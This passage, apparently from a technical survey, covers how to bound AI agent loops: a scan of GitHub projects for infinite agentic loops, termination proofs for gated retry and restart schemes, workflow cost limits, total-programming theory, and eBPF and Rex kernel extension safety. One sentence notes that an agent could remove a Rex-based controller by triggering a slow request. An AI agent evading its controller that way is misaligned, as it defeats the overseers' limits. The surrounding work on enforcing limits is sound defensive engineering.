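Every run of the agent ends within 10 turns, but the reviewer can reject replies forever. If the shop also capped the outer loop at three passes, the agent would take at most 30 turns.

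IAL-Scan keeps a loop as a candidate if it can repeatedly reach a costly operation or one that makes stored data grow, and no limit covers it. Finally, GPT-5.5 reads the relevant code and can discard candidates, for example because the loop occurs only in a test, but it can't add any.

### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 projects from GitHub. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits that the tool missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

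| Pattern | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that start the loop again | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar feedback | 5 |

The most common pattern is the endless retry in `lookup`, except that the program calls a model instead of a database. The LiteRAG project requests a plan from a model, and if the program can't parse the answer, it ignores the error and tries again. If the model makes the same formatting mistake every time, the loop never ends. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds a request for real output to the conversation and calls the model again, so each failure also makes the next call more expensive.

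The researchers also tested whether a language model could find the loops on its own. They gave the 264 projects to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and separately had GPT-5.5 read the files one at a time. Codex found 50 of the 68 loops and GPT-5.5 alone found 23, and both raised far more alerts than IAL-Scan. Codex used about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with 4,200 for IAL-Scan.

This comparison favors IAL-Scan because it counts only the 68 loops that IAL-Scan had reported, so IAL-Scan could not have missed any of them. Codex had only three minutes per project and hit a time or error limit in 75 of them, while the file-by-file method was limited to 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file. Even so, their alerts led the researchers to seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan also uses a language model in its last stage, and when the researchers repeated the whole analysis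 twice, it found 64 and then 60 of the 68 loops.

The researchers confirmed loops that could run forever in 47 of 6,549 projects, or 0.7%, but the share among all agent programs may be different. The collection contains only public Python projects that use one of eight frameworks and have at least one star on GitHub, so it may not resemble the agents that companies run privately. The figure could be too low, because the researchers looked for missed loops only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and nobody checked the other 6,285 by another method. It could also be too high for practical purposes, because the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, and a server's time limit might stop some of them in use.

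In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) checked 835 agent configuration files from GitHub and classified 94.1% as structurally incomplete, for faults such as having no tool that ends the run. That figure is hard to interpret because many projects keep the missing part in their Python code, so only about 54% of the warnings were correct on closer inspection.

### A limit on one loop

Once a loop has a cap, the proof that it ends is short. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose three-verdict rule the refund controller already follows, state it for a loop in which an agent works on a task and a gate checks the result. Leaving out a test for tampering, the procedure is:

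```
run_loop(m, w):
    k = 0
    while k < m:
        k = k + 1
        run the agent
        v = the gate's verdict
        record v
        if v = PASS then return DONE
        if v = INCAPACITY then return ERROR
        if no progress in the last w attempts then return HALT
    return HALT
```

They prove that for any agent and any gate, the loop ends after at most m attempts, provided that each run of the agent and of the gate ends. The measure is m − k, which falls by one in every pass because `k` rises by one and no line lowers it. The proof does not depend on how well the agent works, and the procedure never relies on the agent's claim to have finished.

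The loop stops early if the agent makes no progress for w attempts in a row. If attempt j is the last to make progress, the loop ends after at most j + w attempts, or m if that is smaller. The team tested this with m = 10, w = 3 and a scripted worker that stalled at chosen points. The loop stopped after three attempts when the worker never made progress, and after seven when it stalled after the fourth, as the formula predicts. With real models, a typical turn took 48 seconds, so stopping seven attempts early would save more than five minutes. But j is unknown before the run, so the budget has to cover all m attempts.

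Liu proves a similar theorem for an agent loop with a maximum number of steps, and multiplies that number by the highest price of a call to get a spending limit. If the maximum is 20 steps and the highest price is one cent, the limit is 20 cents. This calculation counts only one paid call per step, although a step in Liu's model includes both a model call and a tool call. If each tool call also costs a cent, the limit is 40 cents. The calculation also has to use the price of a model call for the longest conversation the loop can produce, since each step adds to the messages.

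When a loop reaches its step limit under Liu's rules, it returns whatever value it has at that point, so the shop couldn't tell from the result whether the agent had finished. The procedure above instead returns HALT, which the calling code has to handle.

### Two steps that restart each other

Larger jobs have several such loops. Suppose an agent handles a disputed refund by gathering evidence, writing an assessment and preparing a payment request, with a gate after each step. The shop allows 3 attempts at the evidence, 5 at the assessment and 4 at the payment request, so the whole job takes at most 12 attempts.

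Sometimes a step fails because of an earlier mistake. If the evidence concerns the wrong order, for example, preparing the payment request four times won't help. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow a failed step to restart an earlier one. The earlier step and every step that depends on it then run again with their full number of attempts, since they may have used up the old ones. This breaks the termination proof because the number of attempts left can now increase.

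The shop must also limit the restarts, and the obvious way is to give each step its own limit, as it did for attempts. This can fail. Suppose two steps, P and Q, may each restart the other once, and a restart renews all the limits of the step that it restarts, including its limit on restarts:

```
                            restarts left
                              P     Q
start                         1     1
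P fails and restarts Q        0     1
Q fails and restarts P        1     0
P fails and restarts Q        0     1
Q fails and restarts P        1     0
...
```

Both steps always stay within their limits, but the run never ends, so checking each step separately would not reveal the problem.

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a single limit, R, on the number of restarts in the whole run, which no restart renews. The measure is the pair (restarts left, attempts left), in the same lexicographic order as the orders and pages in the correspondence loop. An attempt lowers the second number. A restart can raise the second number, but it lowers the first. With R = 2, the disputed refund goes through these values in the worst case:

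```
(2,12) ... (2,0)   (1,12) ... (1,0)   (0,12) ... (0,0)
```

Unlike the pair in the correspondence loop, this one also gives a limit, because a restart can never raise the second number above 12. A run with at most R restarts consists of at most R + 1 rounds, and in each round a step makes no more attempts than its own limit allows. Therefore

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the steps' limits)

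For the disputed refund, the bound is (2 + 1) × (3 + 5 + 4) = 36 attempts. A run reaches it if, in each of three rounds, the evidence passes on the third attempt, the assessment passes on the fifth, and the payment request fails four times. The work goes back to the beginning after each of the first two rounds, and the run halts after the third because no restarts are left.

The fix works because nothing renews R. Separate limits that lasted for the whole run would also work, stopping P and Q after at most two restarts. But the shop would have to add up the restart limits of all the steps to find the number of rounds, which R gives directly.

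The formula often overestimates. If the payment step can restart only the assessment, the evidence step never runs again, and the worst case is 12 + 2 × 9 = 30 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the simpler formula so that anyone can apply it to the declared limits without tracing which steps depend on which. The formula can also be used to limit spending. If each attempt is an agent run that costs at most 20 cents, the formula's 36 attempts cost at most $7.20 for the disputed refund, plus the cost of the gates.

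The count of restarts has to survive a crash. If the program kept it only in memory, crashing and resuming would reset it to zero, and the run could again go on forever. The team's software therefore computes the count from a log on disk. When they removed this safeguard to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test never finished, so it didn't report a failure.

A higher limit also gives bad work more chances to pass a gate. Suppose the gate for the assessment wrongly passes 5% of bad assessments, and its mistakes are independent. If the agent writes only bad assessments, the chance that at least one passes is about 23% in five attempts and about 54% in the 15 attempts possible with two restarts. The shop therefore has a reason to keep R small even if model calls are cheap.

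### A design that forbids restarts

Graph Harness, a design that Wei has not yet built, avoids the problem by never reopening a step that has succeeded, failed or otherwise left the run. A planner lays out the steps as a graph without cycles before the run, and the program can't change the graph during the run. Each step has a timeout and a maximum number of retries.

The total time is then at most the sum, over all the steps, of

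timeout × (retries + 1)

plus any time spent waiting for people, which also has a limit. The disputed refund would have 2, 4 and 3 retries, which again makes 12 attempts. At a minute per attempt, it would take at most 12 minutes. As Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, their own formula gives the same number of attempts when R is 0, so the factor R + 1 is the price of allowing restarts.

If the payment step in Graph Harness failed because of bad evidence, the program would first retry it, then change its settings, and only then ask the planner for a new version of the whole plan. Wei's theorem covers only a single version, so a planner that kept producing new versions could keep the job going forever, even though each version ended on time. The shop would need a limit on the number of versions, which would serve the same purpose as R. With at most three versions of 12 attempts each, the job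 could again make at most 36 attempts.

### Adding up the limits of a workflow

*FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) gives rules for calculating such limits from the structure of a workflow. Functional Agent Operating Procedures, or FAOPs, are a notation for the written procedures that a bank or insurer wants agents to follow. A procedure is bounded if every loop has a maximum number of passes, every action has a limit on time and cost, and every question to a person has a deadline. When a procedure reaches one of these limits, it must continue with something that is itself bounded or report a failure, and may not simply try again.

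Suppose the shop writes this procedure for answering a complaint, with a limit on each action:

```
look up the order                        2 s    $0.00
repeat up to 3 times:
    draft a reply                       30 s    $0.02
    check the reply                      5 s    $0.01
if the refund is over $100:
    ask a member of staff            3,600 s    $0.00
else:
    have a model examine the photos     20 s    $0.05
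```

A compiler adds the times and costs of consecutive steps, and multiplies those of a loop's body by the maximum number of passes. At a branch, it uses the longer time and the higher cost, even if they come from different sides. The result is 2 + 3 × 35 + 3,600 = 3,707 seconds and 3 × $0.03 + $0.05 = $0.14, ignoring small overheads that the full rules include. No run can reach both figures, because a large refund costs at most 9 cents and a small one takes at most 127 seconds. For steps that run at the same time, the compiler uses the longest time but adds all the costs.

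Procedures can call one another, but none may call itself, even through others. The compiler can therefore start with the procedures that call no others and then move on to their callers. These rules also allow a restart from the first step, written as an outer loop around the steps. Three passes through inner loops of 3, 5 and 4 attempts give the same 36 attempts.

Shanghooshabad proves that if the software running a bounded procedure enforces the calculated limits, every run either finishes or reports failure within them. The guarantee doesn't cover success, so a procedure that reported failure on every complaint would satisfy it.

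### Timeouts as a premise of the proof

The theorems of Liu and of Bhardwaj and colleagues both assume that every call to a model ends. Wei and Shanghooshabad instead require a time limit on each action, which makes the assumption true in practice. A model call goes over a network to another company's computers, and it may never return. If that happened in the first attempt, `k` would stay at 1 and m − k would stop falling, so the cap on attempts would never take effect. The guarantee that the loop ends therefore depends on the timer on the model call.

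Stopping an agent mid-task can waste the work it has done. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the time limit for the agent to write a handover note. With a ten-minute limit and one minute reserved, the agent works for nine minutes and has one minute to write, so the total is still ten.

The same software never stops a gate early, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. A gate that hangs could stall a run that is within all its other limits. If the gate is ordinary code, a verifier can prove that it terminates, using a measure like those for `decide`. But some gates run a test suite on a program the agent wrote, and that program may loop forever. Such a gate should set a time limit on the agent's program and return REJECT when it expires, since the agent is responsible for that code.

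Shanghooshabad warns that a local timeout doesn't limit the cost of a remote operation that keeps running. If the shop's software gives up on a model call after a minute, the provider may still finish the answer and charge for it. Payments are more dangerous, because a bank may complete one after the shop has stopped waiting, and a retry would then pay the customer twice. Wei sets tighter retry limits for actions that change something than for actions that only read, but the shop also needs to check with the bank whether the first payment went through before it retries.

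Steps that wait for a person also need deadlines. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude runs awaiting approval from their theorem, because no limit on the software can make a person answer. Wei cancels a step when nobody replies in time, so a refund still awaiting approval is not issued.

### Limits that nothing enforced

These proofs apply to a written description of a procedure, which the software may not follow. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work of a limit that was declared but not enforced, including one in the assumptions of one of their propositions. The shop could have calculated its 36 attempts from a configuration file with the same fault, in which case the actual run could have made any number of attempts.

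For a time, the rule that stops a stuck agent didn't work for any agent running as a separate process. The software was supposed to compare the agent's files with a snapshot from the previous attempt, but nothing updated the snapshot. A test in which the agent makes steady progress and finishes can't reveal this fault, because the rule is never triggered. The team found they had to construct runs in which the agent stalled. The shop should likewise test each limit with a run that is certain to reach it, such as a model call that never returns or two steps that keep restarting each other.

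A run can also stay within every limit without doing any work. While Bhardwaj and colleagues were preparing their paper, one of their loops used all its attempts and returned HALT on every run, as the theorem requires. The software had withheld a setting that the agent program needed to start, so the program exited at once and returned nothing. The log recorded four failed attempts, although the agent had never run. The shop could avoid this by requiring evidence that the model replied before it counts an attempt, and by stopping the run with an error if there is none. Restarting the step would only repeat the empty attempts until the limit ran out.

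## The expressive power given up, and ways to get it back

Every method described so far rejects some harmless programs, though a programmer could usually rewrite them in a form it accepts. But a language in which every program ends can't express certain functions at all. The best-known example is the language's own interpreter.

### Why a total language can't run its own programs

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Suppose the shop writes its controller in a total language and wants managers to add rules while the controller is running. The controller would need a function `interp(p, n)` that takes a rule `p` and an input `n` and returns whatever the rule returns on that input. Computers store text as numbers, so `p` can be a number, and for simplicity so can the input and the result. If the language could express `interp`, it could also express this:

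```
contrary(n) = interp(n, n) + 1
```

`contrary` is itself a program, so its text is some number k. Running it on its own text gives

contrary(k) = interp(k, k) + 1 = contrary(k) + 1

In a total language `contrary(k)` must be a number, but no number is one more than itself, so the language can't express `interp`. In an ordinary language the same definition causes no contradiction, because `contrary(k)` calls itself forever and never returns a value.

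The missing function is total, since every program it would run ends. So every total language leaves out some total functions, and a more permissive termination checker can narrow this gap but not close it. McBride made this point in a 2003 mailing-list post, *on termination*, and added that no checker is the most general. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) had similarly concluded from the halting problem that a language that can describe arbitrarily complex computations can also describe endless ones.

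Turner gave two reasons why programmers could do without an interpreter for their own language. First, a stronger total language can contain the interpreter for a weaker one, as Lean does for Cedar, and a still stronger language can contain the interpreter for that. The shop could let managers write rules in a small language that the controller interprets. Second, a total language can contain its own compiler, which translates a program without running it. If managers need the full language, the shop can compile and verify each new rule and then install a new version of the controller.

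The argument depends on treating the code of every program as an ordinary number. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg published a self-interpreter for a language in which every program ends, something many specialists had thought impossible. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that their definition of a self-interpreter was loose enough for almost any total language to have one. Bauer's version deliberately exploits this looseness. The code for a program is a pair containing a number and the program itself, and the interpreter just returns the program, so it doesn't help a shop whose managers send in their rules as text.

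### Blum's size theorem

Other functions can be written in a total language, but only as extremely long programs. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, and Robert Harper restated it for total languages in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). For any total language for functions on numbers, and any rate of growth, such as 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, there is a function whose shortest program has some length n in an ordinary language but is longer than 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> in the total language.

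The proof reuses the trick behind `contrary`. Take every program in the total language that is at most F characters long. There are finitely many, so number them P<sub>0</sub> to P<sub>m</sub> and define

```
differ(i) = P_i(i) + 1    if i is at most m
            0             otherwise
```

None of these programs computes `differ`, because P<sub>i</sub> and `differ` give different results on input i. The total language can still express `differ` as a finite table followed by zeros, but the program must be longer than F characters. In an ordinary language, a short program can compute `differ` using an interpreter for the total language, perhaps 50,000 characters long, and a formula for F. If the formula is 2<sup>2<sup>1,000,000</sup></sup>, it adds only a few characters, while the total version needs more characters than there are atoms in the universe.

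Harper attributes the difference to where the termination proof goes. In a total language the code itself has to contain the proof, while in an ordinary language the programmer can keep it elsewhere or never write it down.

The overhead is far smaller for real control code. For the function that follows replacement orders back to the first purchase, the evidence of termination was one comparison of order numbers and a branch for orders that failed it. Unlike `differ`, no refund rule has to run every program up to an astronomical length.

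A deadline reduces the loss of expressive power further. Turner described a "sledge-hammer" method that makes any algorithm total if its running time has a computable limit. The method calculates the limit and uses it as a step counter, and the resulting function returns the same answers as the original. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) says that if an algorithm takes fewer than about 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup> steps on an input of size N, some language without unbounded loops can express it. For an input of size 10, that number has 309 digits, so a controller that must answer within five seconds could never use a computation that needs more steps.

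### Turner's case for total programming

Turner thought that programmers would gain more than they lost. In 2004, in *Total Functional Programming*, Turner argued that partial functions do more damage than people commonly recognise to the idea of treating a program as a set of equations. A retelling of the article by the blogger etorreborre (2012) includes this example:

```
loop(n) = 1 + loop(n)
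```

Setting n to 0 in the definition of `loop` gives `loop(0) = loop(0) + 1`, and subtracting `loop(0)` from both sides gives 0 = 1. A total language rejects such definitions, so a reviewer can replace any function call in the controller with the function's definition and simplify the result as in school algebra.

Turner's 1995 paper adds that the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result in a total language. An ordinary language could have four versions of "and", which differ in what happens if the left or the right side never finishes. In a total language both sides always finish, so there is only one version. The shop could check the customer's history before, after or while checking the order, and the decision would be the same.

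Turner's proposed language allowed only structural recursion, but it is much more expressive than that restriction suggests because its functions can take other functions as arguments. A result of Kurt Gödel's implies that such a language can express every function that can be proved total from the usual axioms of arithmetic. Turner estimated, from impression rather than a count, that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already had the required form.

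Many other algorithms need a different data structure to be structurally recursive. Idris rejected quicksort, but a program can make exactly the same comparisons by putting the items into a tree and reading them out in order. The fast way to calculate a power halves the exponent at each step, which isn't structural recursion, but going through the exponent's binary digits one by one is. Turner had no natural structurally recursive version of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor.

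The other standard objection is that an operating system must never end, which Turner answered with streams. In a 2007 discussion titled *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded*, McBride replied that an operating system is supposed to stay responsive, and that a total program on streams does. Turner's version of the guardedness check can still be awkward. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes by filtering multiples out of an endless stream, and to write it in Turner's language the programmer has to include a limit on how far away the next prime can be.

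### Recursion as a request

A language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that a computer could carry out. Supporters of total programming usually concede that their languages are not Turing-complete. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* argues that this concession is mistaken, because a total function can describe a computation that may never end and leave something else to run it.

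Suppose the shop wants to know how many times it has replaced a faulty kettle. The natural function calls itself on the earlier order, and a verifier rejects it because two orders might replace each other. McBride's version returns a request where the recursive call would have been:

```
chain_length(o) =
    case o.replaces of
        none:     done(0)
        order p:  ask(p, n -> done(n + 1))
```

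`ask` contains the order whose chain length the function needs and an instruction to return that length plus 1. `chain_length` never calls itself, so it ends immediately on every order, including one in a circular pair. For a kettle that the shop has replaced twice, it returns a request for the chain length of the second order. The program running the function then applies it to that order, gets a request for the chain length of the first order, applies it again and gets 0. The program then follows the two instructions, each of which adds 1, and gets 2.

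The shop can now choose how to carry out the requests. It can allow a fixed number of them and give up after that, which is the step counter that McBride calls petrol. Or it can use a type that Venanzio Capretta proposed for computations that may not end. A value of Capretta's delay type has one of two forms:

```
now(x)      the result is x
later(d)    no result yet, and d is the rest of the computation
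```

The twice-replaced kettle gives `later(later(now(2)))`, with one `later` for each request. A circular pair of orders gives an endless `later(later(later(...)))`. This value is still productive because each `later` counts as an output, and the surrounding program regains control after every step. The program can then continue, answer the waiting agent with "pending", or stop and return `cannot_decide`.

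A third way is to prove that the function always eventually stops making requests. Ana Bove and Capretta developed a method for stating what must be proved, and McBride showed how to generate that statement automatically from a function written with requests. If the shop proves this statement for every order, it gets an ordinary total function, which a compiler can make run exactly like the original recursive one. The Idris module *Data.Recursion.Free*, partly based on McBride's paper, lets a programmer run a function written with requests for a limited time, or to completion once there is a proof.

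Requests are enough to describe any computation. A Turing machine, a simple standard model of a computer, repeats one step until it reaches a stopping state. McBride models this with a total function that checks whether the machine has stopped and, if not, requests the result from the machine's next state. The paper also includes an interpreter for a small programming language whose programs may run forever.

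A total language can interpret itself this way. If `interp` returns a delayed number, `contrary(k)` becomes an endless series of `later` steps, and the contradiction no longer arises. The interaction trees in McCann's model of governed agents likewise combine requests with silent steps, which allows governance in that model to preserve an agent's expressive power.

McBride concludes that the difference between total and partial languages "is in what you can promise". The type of `chain_length` shows every caller that an answer may not come, and the check for missing cases forces callers to handle that case. But the method doesn't make termination easier to prove. McBride acknowledges that for every total language there are true statements about termination that can't be proved in it, including the statement that its own evaluator terminates.

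### How the Linux kernel checks eBPF programs

Like Cedar, the Linux verifier for eBPF programs at first allowed no loops, but it has since accepted more and more kinds of repetition. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF lets users load programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and run them at designated points after the verifier has checked them. A program that hangs inside the kernel can freeze the machine. Some eBPF programs are effectively controllers. One that runs when a network packet arrives can pass or drop the packet, and a company could use another to restrict which servers an AI agent can contact.

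Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust, and a compiler turns them into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the verifier examines. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier first checks how the jumps connect the instructions, then simulates the program along every possible path, tracking what each register (a storage slot in the processor) could contain. At the start, register R1 holds a pointer, which is the address of some data. If the program copies R1 to R2, R2 holds a pointer too. If it adds R1 to itself, the verifier treats the result as a plain number, because the sum of two addresses isn't a valid address, and won't let the program use it to read memory.

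The number of paths can grow very fast. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *State Pruning* (2025) talk use a program like this:

```
1: ...
2: if ... goto 4
3: ...
4: ...
5: ...
6: exit
```

One path goes through all six instructions. The other jumps from instruction 2 to 4 and repeats the last three, so the verifier has to simulate nine instructions in total. Twenty such jumps in a row would create more than a million paths.

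State pruning avoids most of this work. At points such as instruction 4, the verifier saves what it has worked out about the registers. When another path arrives there, it compares the new state with the saved one and stops if the saved one covers it. For example, if a register could hold anything from 0 to 100 on the first path and can hold only 0 to 50 on the second, the verifier has already checked every case on the second path. If the ranges were the other way round, it would have to continue, because it wouldn't have checked the values from 51 to 100.

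### From no loops to loop helpers

| Linux version | Repetition the verifier accepts | Why the program ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 (2014) | None | Every jump goes forward, through at most 4,096 instructions |
| 5.3 (2019) | Loops it can simulate to the end | The simulation reached the exit on every path |
| 5.17 (2022) | `bpf_loop`, which repeats a function | The kernel counts the passes |
| 6.4 (2023) | Loops over an iterator supplied by the kernel | The iterator runs out of elements |

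The original reasoning, given in an early version of the Linux kernel's documentation, was that any program with at most 4,096 instructions ends quickly. A programmer who needed a loop had the compiler write out its body once for every pass, which made programs longer and didn't always work.

Linux 5.2 raised the limit for programs loaded by privileged users to 1 million instructions explored during the verifier's analysis, according to the Linux kernel's *bpf* questions and answers. Programs from unprivileged users may still have only 4,096 instructions. The verifier also limits branches, nested calls and saved states. If it hasn't finished simulating a program within 1 million instructions, the kernel rejects the program, even if it would have ended.

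Linux 5.3 allowed loops by having the verifier simulate each pass. eBPF Docs gives the example of a loop with a 20-instruction body and a few branches that runs up to 100 times, which uses a few thousand of the million instructions the verifier can simulate. Pruning rarely reduces that number, because the loop's counter has a different value on each pass. Even without branches, the verifier reaches its limit after 50,000 passes through a 20-instruction body. If the simulation returns to the same place on the same path and nothing has changed, the verifier reports an infinite loop.

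`bpf_loop` works much like McBride's requests. The program gives the kernel a function and a number of passes, up to 2<sup>23</sup> (about 8 million), and the kernel repeats the function. The verifier has to check that the function is safe to repeat, but it doesn't simulate millions of passes. The iterators in kernel version 6.4 let programmers write the same thing as an ordinary loop that requests the next number from the kernel until there are none left.

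These helpers keep the proof of termination but weaken the limit on running time. If the function passed to `bpf_loop` also calls `bpf_loop`, the inner function can run about 70 trillion times. At one nanosecond per run, that takes more than 19 hours, and the verifier accepts such a program. *Exploring Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, therefore proposes adding a mechanism to eBPF that stops programs while they run.

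### Harmless programs the verifier rejects

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects for changes that programmers had made to satisfy the verifier. They found 72, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every one. With two more cases reported by other projects, the changes were of these kinds:

| What the programmers did | Cases |
|---|---|
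| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Got the compiler to produce different bytecode | 22 |
| Rewrote code so that the verifier could follow it | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

These figures show why the verifier rejects good programs, but not how often, because the team looked only for problems with it. None of the categories involves a function that a total language can't express.

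BMC, a program that speeds up the Memcached storage system by answering requests inside the kernel, ran into the eBPF verifier's limits. It needed only two eBPF programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic, but its developers had to split it into seven. They also had to restrict the size of the data it handled, because the loop that read each packet had too many jumps, even though the code correctly checked for the end of the packet.

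In Cilium, a widely used networking project, the compiler turned correct C code into bytecode that the verifier rejected. The kernel's interface declares one field as a 32-bit number, although it represents a pointer to the packet. The compiler therefore copied the field with a 32-bit instruction, after which the verifier treated the pointer as a plain number and blocked the program from reading the packet. The error message referred only to the bytecode. The developers had to write that line in assembly language to prevent the compiler from using the 32-bit copy.

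In another Cilium case, which the team's preprint *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* describes in more detail, two branches of a program shared code that checked a network policy. When the branches merged, the verifier stopped treating a value as a pointer. The developers fixed this by giving each branch its own copy of the check.

Jia and colleagues call this mismatch the language-verifier gap. A program that follows the rules of C and compiles can still break the verifier's rules, which are partly undocumented and change from one kernel version to the next. Many eBPF programs pass only when compiled at one particular optimisation level.

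### Bugs in the verifier

Some rejections come from bugs in the verifier. One version mishandled fixed offsets from a pointer and rejected a correct Cilium program. The kernel's developers had fixed the bug, but not in every kernel version that Cilium's users ran, so Cilium changed its own code.

Mistakes that make the verifier unsound are worse, because it then accepts unsafe programs. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how the verifier calculated the range of a value after a 32-bit comparison. The verifier accepted a program that could read and write memory outside its limits, which let an ordinary user take over the machine. Linux and its major distributions have since moved away from letting unprivileged users load eBPF programs. Jia and colleagues point out that eBPF now aims to prevent accidents by trusted programmers, not attacks by hostile ones.

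### Rex, a safe language with a timer

Rex, which Jia and colleagues built, has no verifier in the kernel. Programmers write in Rust, and Rex forbids the features that let a Rust program bypass the compiler's safety checks. These programs connect to the rest of the kernel through a library of about 3,500 lines, which the team wrote and users have to trust. Rex doesn't restrict loops or recursion, or limit a program's size.

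Rex enforces termination with a timer on each processor core, which fires at regular intervals. If a Rex program has run for too long, the timer redirects it to code that releases its locks and returns an error to the kernel. If the program is in the middle of a kernel function, Rex waits for the function to return, since stopping there could leave the kernel's records inconsistent. Rex can't stop programs that run inside certain high-priority interrupts.

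To test the design, the team rewrote BMC for Rex and ran both versions on the same server. They measured the last two rows with small programs made for the purpose:

| | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| BMC requests per second, on 8 cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |
| Lines of code in BMC | 513, in C | 326, in Rust |
| Time to run an empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
| Time to take and release a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |

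Memcached without either program handled 365,000 requests per second. So Rex's checks barely slow this application, although taking a lock is about 40% slower. The saving in code is harder to interpret because it comes from one program, which Rex's own developers rewrote, and because Rust has built-in functions for searching text that C lacks. Jia and colleagues reply that the shorter version would fail the eBPF verifier even if someone compiled it to bytecode.

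The paper's criticism of eBPF is partly out of date. It states that the verifier rejects any program containing a backward jump, but the verifier has accepted loops from privileged users since Linux 5.3. The paper acknowledges that the limit on explored instructions, which caused much of BMC's trouble, has grown since BMC's developers split their program.

The larger problem for a controller is that when the timer goes off, Rex removes the program from the kernel, along with any others that share its stored data. Rex uses the kernel's standard stall timeout, 21 seconds by default, as both the time limit and the interval between checks, so a program that starts just after one check can run for almost 42 seconds. If the program was deciding which servers an agent could contact, the agent could get rid of its controller by finding one sufficiently slow request. The same would happen if the program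 called `unwrap()` on an error, as Cloudflare's proxy did.

Rex also requires its users to trust the Rust compiler instead of the eBPF verifier, which is smaller. The team argues that people can upgrade a compiler more easily than a kernel, and suggests that tools for proving Rust programs correct could eventually rule out some of the errors that Rex now catches at runtime. Jia and Qin (2025) presented the project to kernel developers in December 2025, in *Rex and its integration with Rust-for-Linux*.

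### Repairing the verifier instead

Other researchers would rather keep the verifier and make it more reliable. In 2023 Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues translated its range calculations from the kernel's C code into logical formulas and checked them with a solver. Across 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, they found new bugs in older versions and proved the calculations sound in the latest. A proof like this rules out the kind of error Paul exploited, but it covers only one part of the verifier, and somebody has to repeat it when the code changes.

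*Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) describes a system that protects the kernel even if the verifier is wrong, by keeping a running program within the approximations the verifier used when it accepted the program. This reduced the code users must trust by a factor of 4.5 and slowed programs by 1.2% on average.

Neither approach helps when the verifier rejects a harmless program, a problem that a proposal called BCF addresses. When the verifier can't establish a fact, it requests a proof from software outside the kernel. That software does the slow search, and the kernel only has to check the result. Jia and colleagues object that programmers still have to state some safety conditions, and that the language-verifier gap remains because BCF still relies on the verifier.

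*Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) proposes small languages for particular tasks, designed so that every valid program compiles to bytecode that the verifier accepts. Only the language's designer then has to understand the verifier, and everyone else gets error messages about their own code. A refund shop could use the same idea for its rules. The daily limit in Lustre is already close to this, because its `step` function has no loops, so a verifier like the kernel's would have only forward jumps to simulate.
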